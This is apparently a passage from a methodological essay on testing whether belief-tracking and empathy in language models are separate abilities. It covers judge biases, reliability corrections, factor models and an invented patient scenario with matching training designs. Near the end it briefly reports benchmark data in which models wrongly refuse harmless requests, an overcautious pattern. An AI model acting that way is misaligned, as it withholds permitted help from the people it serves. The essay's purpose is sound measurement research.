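An AI judge that scores a reply's warmth and understanding together can also create a link between the two scores, because a good impression of one may raise the score for the other. Psychologists call this a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it with 12 AI judges and 2,377 student essays. Asking for each score in a separate request halved the effect in one test. The study found no credible evidence that AI judges were more prone to it than trained people, so replacing the AI judge with one person who scores everything wouldn't solve the problem.

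Sunkavalli also found that two AI judges that agreed equally well with human scores could differ in strictness by 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, and that replacing a judge with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. If a study used different versions of a judge before and after training a model, a more lenient second version could make the model appear to have become warmer.

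### How noise and ceilings imitate separation

Method variance mostly makes abilities look too closely linked. Unreliable scores have the opposite effect. Reliability, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, define it, means that results stay consistent across occasions, contexts and raters. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without random error:

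$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_B\times\text{reliability}_E}}$$

With an observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, the corrected correlation is about 0.55. The correction also widens the uncertainty. With 20 models, the interval would run from −0.30 to 1.20, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1.

Noise in the index of general ability matters just as much. In the earlier example, suppose the belief and empathy scores each have a reliability of 0.90 and the index has a reliability of 0.80. Correcting all three correlations for this noise changes the partial correlation from 0.09 to −0.59, from almost no link to a strong negative one. When both abilities are so closely tied to general ability, small errors in measuring it can change the result.

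AI judges can have these problems. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that verdicts changed 13.6% of the time on average when a judgment was repeated. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges often scored preferred replies above 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly lower, which led to many ties. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared ten frontier models and found that, on three of four question sets, differences between models accounted for only 1.9–4.2% of the variation in scores. At 3%, even if everything else averaged out perfectly, each model would need about 75 scored replies to reach a reliability of 0.70.

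The formula can't repair a ceiling effect like the one on the classic false-belief task. The solution there is to use harder questions.

Reliable ratings can still measure the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two human panels that had rated the same 1,600 text summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03–0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so correcting for noise did not reveal that the panels valued different things. Clinicians and people in distress might similarly disagree about what makes a supportive reply caring.

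### Estimating abilities from many tests

Kearns proposes a statistical model that builds in the effect of size. A larger model tends to have stronger hidden abilities, and those abilities then raise its scores:

$$f=w\log n+\varepsilon,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(b)=Lf+e$$

Here n is the number of parameters, f is a list of hidden abilities, and b is a list of benchmark scores. The weights w are how much each ability grows with size, and L is how much each ability matters for each benchmark. ε and e are the unexplained variation. The logit function stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together.

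Applying the proposal here would require running several belief tests and several empathy tests on many models. Researchers would specify in advance which tests belong to which ability, then check whether two hidden abilities explain the scores better than one. They would also need to check whether the two abilities are still related after accounting for model size. Developers of the strongest models often don't publish the models' sizes, so researchers would have to use an independent index of general ability instead.

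Kearns's own results show how much technical choices matter. A simpler version without the logit found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance shared by the tasks. In the full version, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was model size, but the change of scale seems to have broken it up, because a version with the logit but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). If rescaling the scores can change how many abilities appear, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

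### Relations that the data could contradict

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should begin with theory. A nomological network, which the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955, is a set of stated relations between constructs and the tests that measure them. Under this proposal, researchers would write the network, build a benchmark for each narrow task, check whether the scores relate as predicted, and revise the benchmarks or the theory if the scores don't.

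A network for the present question might include these predictions:

- **False-belief stories and questions about who heard what in a conversation should agree closely.** Human theory-of-mind tests often fail this kind of check.
- **Belief questions and questions about outdated photographs should be related.** Sahin and colleagues found that mostly the same attention heads respond to both.
- **Correct answers about beliefs should predict replies that take those beliefs into account, though imperfectly.** Models often fail to act on what they know.
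- **People's ratings of warmth should agree with an AI judge's ratings.** Reply length shouldn't explain the agreement.
- **Belief scores and warmth ratings should be nearly unrelated among models of equal general ability.** This is the claim of separation itself.

The condition in the last prediction is essential. Freiesleben's example of a network treats reasoning and emotional intelligence as independent, but models' scores on the two would probably correlate however well researchers built the tests, because better models do better on nearly everything.

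When a prediction fails, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben suggests suspecting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible, but it makes unwelcome results easy to explain away. If warmth and belief scores stayed linked, a defender of separation could always blame the belief test. To prevent this, researchers could require the tests to pass the first four checks before anyone looks at the fifth.

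Freiesleben also discusses a stricter standard from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models because researchers know so little about how they work internally. But Borsboom's objection that correlations are never enough applies here, because a network can fit the data perfectly and still not show what would happen to one ability if the other changed.

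### One item that crosses belief with distress

In this invented example, Dana is writing to a chatbot. The hospital moved her surgery from May 20 to May 3. It is now May 7, and she is hurt that her brother hasn't called since the operation. Two parts of the conversation vary independently, which gives four versions.

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew, from an earlier message | "Only Mum knows the new date." | "Mum and my brother know the new date." |
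| Wording of the latest message | "He hasn't even called. I can't stop crying." | "He hasn't called. I'm wondering what to do." |

If Dana's mother was the only one who knew the surgery had happened, Dana's brother may well think it is still two weeks away. If he was told, his silence needs another explanation. The scoring key for belief use therefore has one criterion, which is whether the reply raises the possibility that he doesn't know the surgery has happened. A correct reply does so only in the first case. The key should also specify that "he may have forgotten the date" doesn't count.

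A model's score is the percentage of replies that raise this possibility when only the mother knew, minus the percentage that raise it when the brother was told. If the figures are 80% and 15%, the score is 65 points. Because "maybe he doesn't know yet" is also the most comforting thing to tell Dana, a model might write it every time just to console her. The subtraction gives such a model a score of zero.

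Different raters would score warmth, without seeing the key or the belief scores. Researchers would have to decide what else these raters see. Raters who read the whole conversation might mark down a reply for missing that the brother wasn't told, so their warmth ratings would partly measure belief-tracking. Showing raters only Dana's latest message would hide that mistake from them, but it would also make the test more likely to find a separation. The best solution is to use both groups. The second group's ratings would measure warmth of wording, and the difference between the groups' ratings would show how much a belief error lowers the rating when raters can detect it.

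Two additions would make a wrong reply easier to interpret. In a separate copy of the conversation, researchers could ask whether the brother knows that the surgery has happened. If the model answers correctly but its reply to Dana doesn't reflect that answer, it tracked the belief and didn't use it. In another version, they could replace the brother with a physiotherapy app that hasn't sent Dana her exercises because nobody gave it the new date. A model that fails with both the app and the brother has trouble with outdated information in general.

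Researchers can't test the separation with just one situation, however carefully they vary it. In Dana's case, the accurate reply is also a kind one, while in the vet clinic case, an accurate reply leaves out the most obvious thing to sympathize about. A full test would need many situations of both types, plus some in which the belief doesn't affect how comforting the reply is.

### Reading the results

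The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Evidence | Separate abilities | Empathy depends on belief-tracking | A shared general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief use and warmth across models | Little or no link | Clear link | Clear link |
| The same, at equal general ability | Little or no link | Clear link | Little or no link |
| Training only belief-tracking | Belief use improves, warmth doesn't | Warmth improves too, mostly where beliefs matter | Warmth improves too, along with math and the app version |

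The explanations can overlap, since two abilities could both benefit from general ability and still be separate in every other way. Their scores would then match the last column in the first two rows and the "separate abilities" column in the third. This combination seems quite likely for language models, but no study of correlations alone could confirm it.

The distressed wording tests whether responding to distress interferes with using beliefs. It does if a model uses the brother's belief when Dana is calm but not when she is crying. Kanske and colleagues found a similar effect in some people watching upsetting videos. Such interference in a model would be compatible with two separate abilities, but a good score on neutral stories would then be weak evidence of how the model treats someone who is upset.

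### Training in both directions

Training experiments avoid much of the general-ability problem because every copy starts from the same model. Each existing experiment has lacked something important, such as a belief test after warmth training. A complete design would include four main copies, shown here with invented scores.

| Copy | Belief use (points) | Warmth (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50 | 60 |
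| Trained on beliefs | 70 | 60 |
| Trained on warmth | 50 | 80 |
| Trained on both | 70 | 80 |

The two middle copies form a double dissociation. The last copy has both the best belief score and the best warmth rating, which rules out a trade-off between accuracy and reassurance. The four copies show the reversed association that Dunn and Kirsner recommended.

A trade-off is a real concern in one part of Desai and colleagues' data. Some benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and others measure whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on the first kind tend to do badly on the second, so many pairs of models would meet the basic criterion for a double dissociation. But one general tendency towards caution could produce the whole pattern.

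A convincing double dissociation in a model would have to meet several other criteria:

- **Matched controls.** One extra copy would train on the same stories with purely factual questions, and another on the same conversations in a neutral tone, as in Shi and colleagues' study.
- **A limit, set in advance, on what counts as no change.** To pin down a change in a percentage to within five points either way, researchers could need about 770 independent replies before training and as many after it.
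- **Transfer to a different test.** Training on Dana-style conversations should also improve performance on, for instance, FANToM. Otherwise it may have taught only one format.
- **Repetition.** The result should hold for several starting models and more than one training run, since a single run could have unusual side effects.

Tests that switch off parts of a model need similar checks. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model with one missing chosen parameters and one missing random parameters. It also spreads the damage across layers, so one critical layer can't explain the result. If removing random parameters harmed belief-tracking as much as removing the chosen ones, the chosen ones would have no special connection with beliefs.

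Transfer may be the hardest criterion to meet. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's language resemble a form of aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage. Searches on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about sandwiches, often found some of the same heads, but removing a set found on one task rarely produced the intended disorder on the other. A set of "belief heads" found only with stories about moved objects could fail in the same way on Dana's message about her brother.
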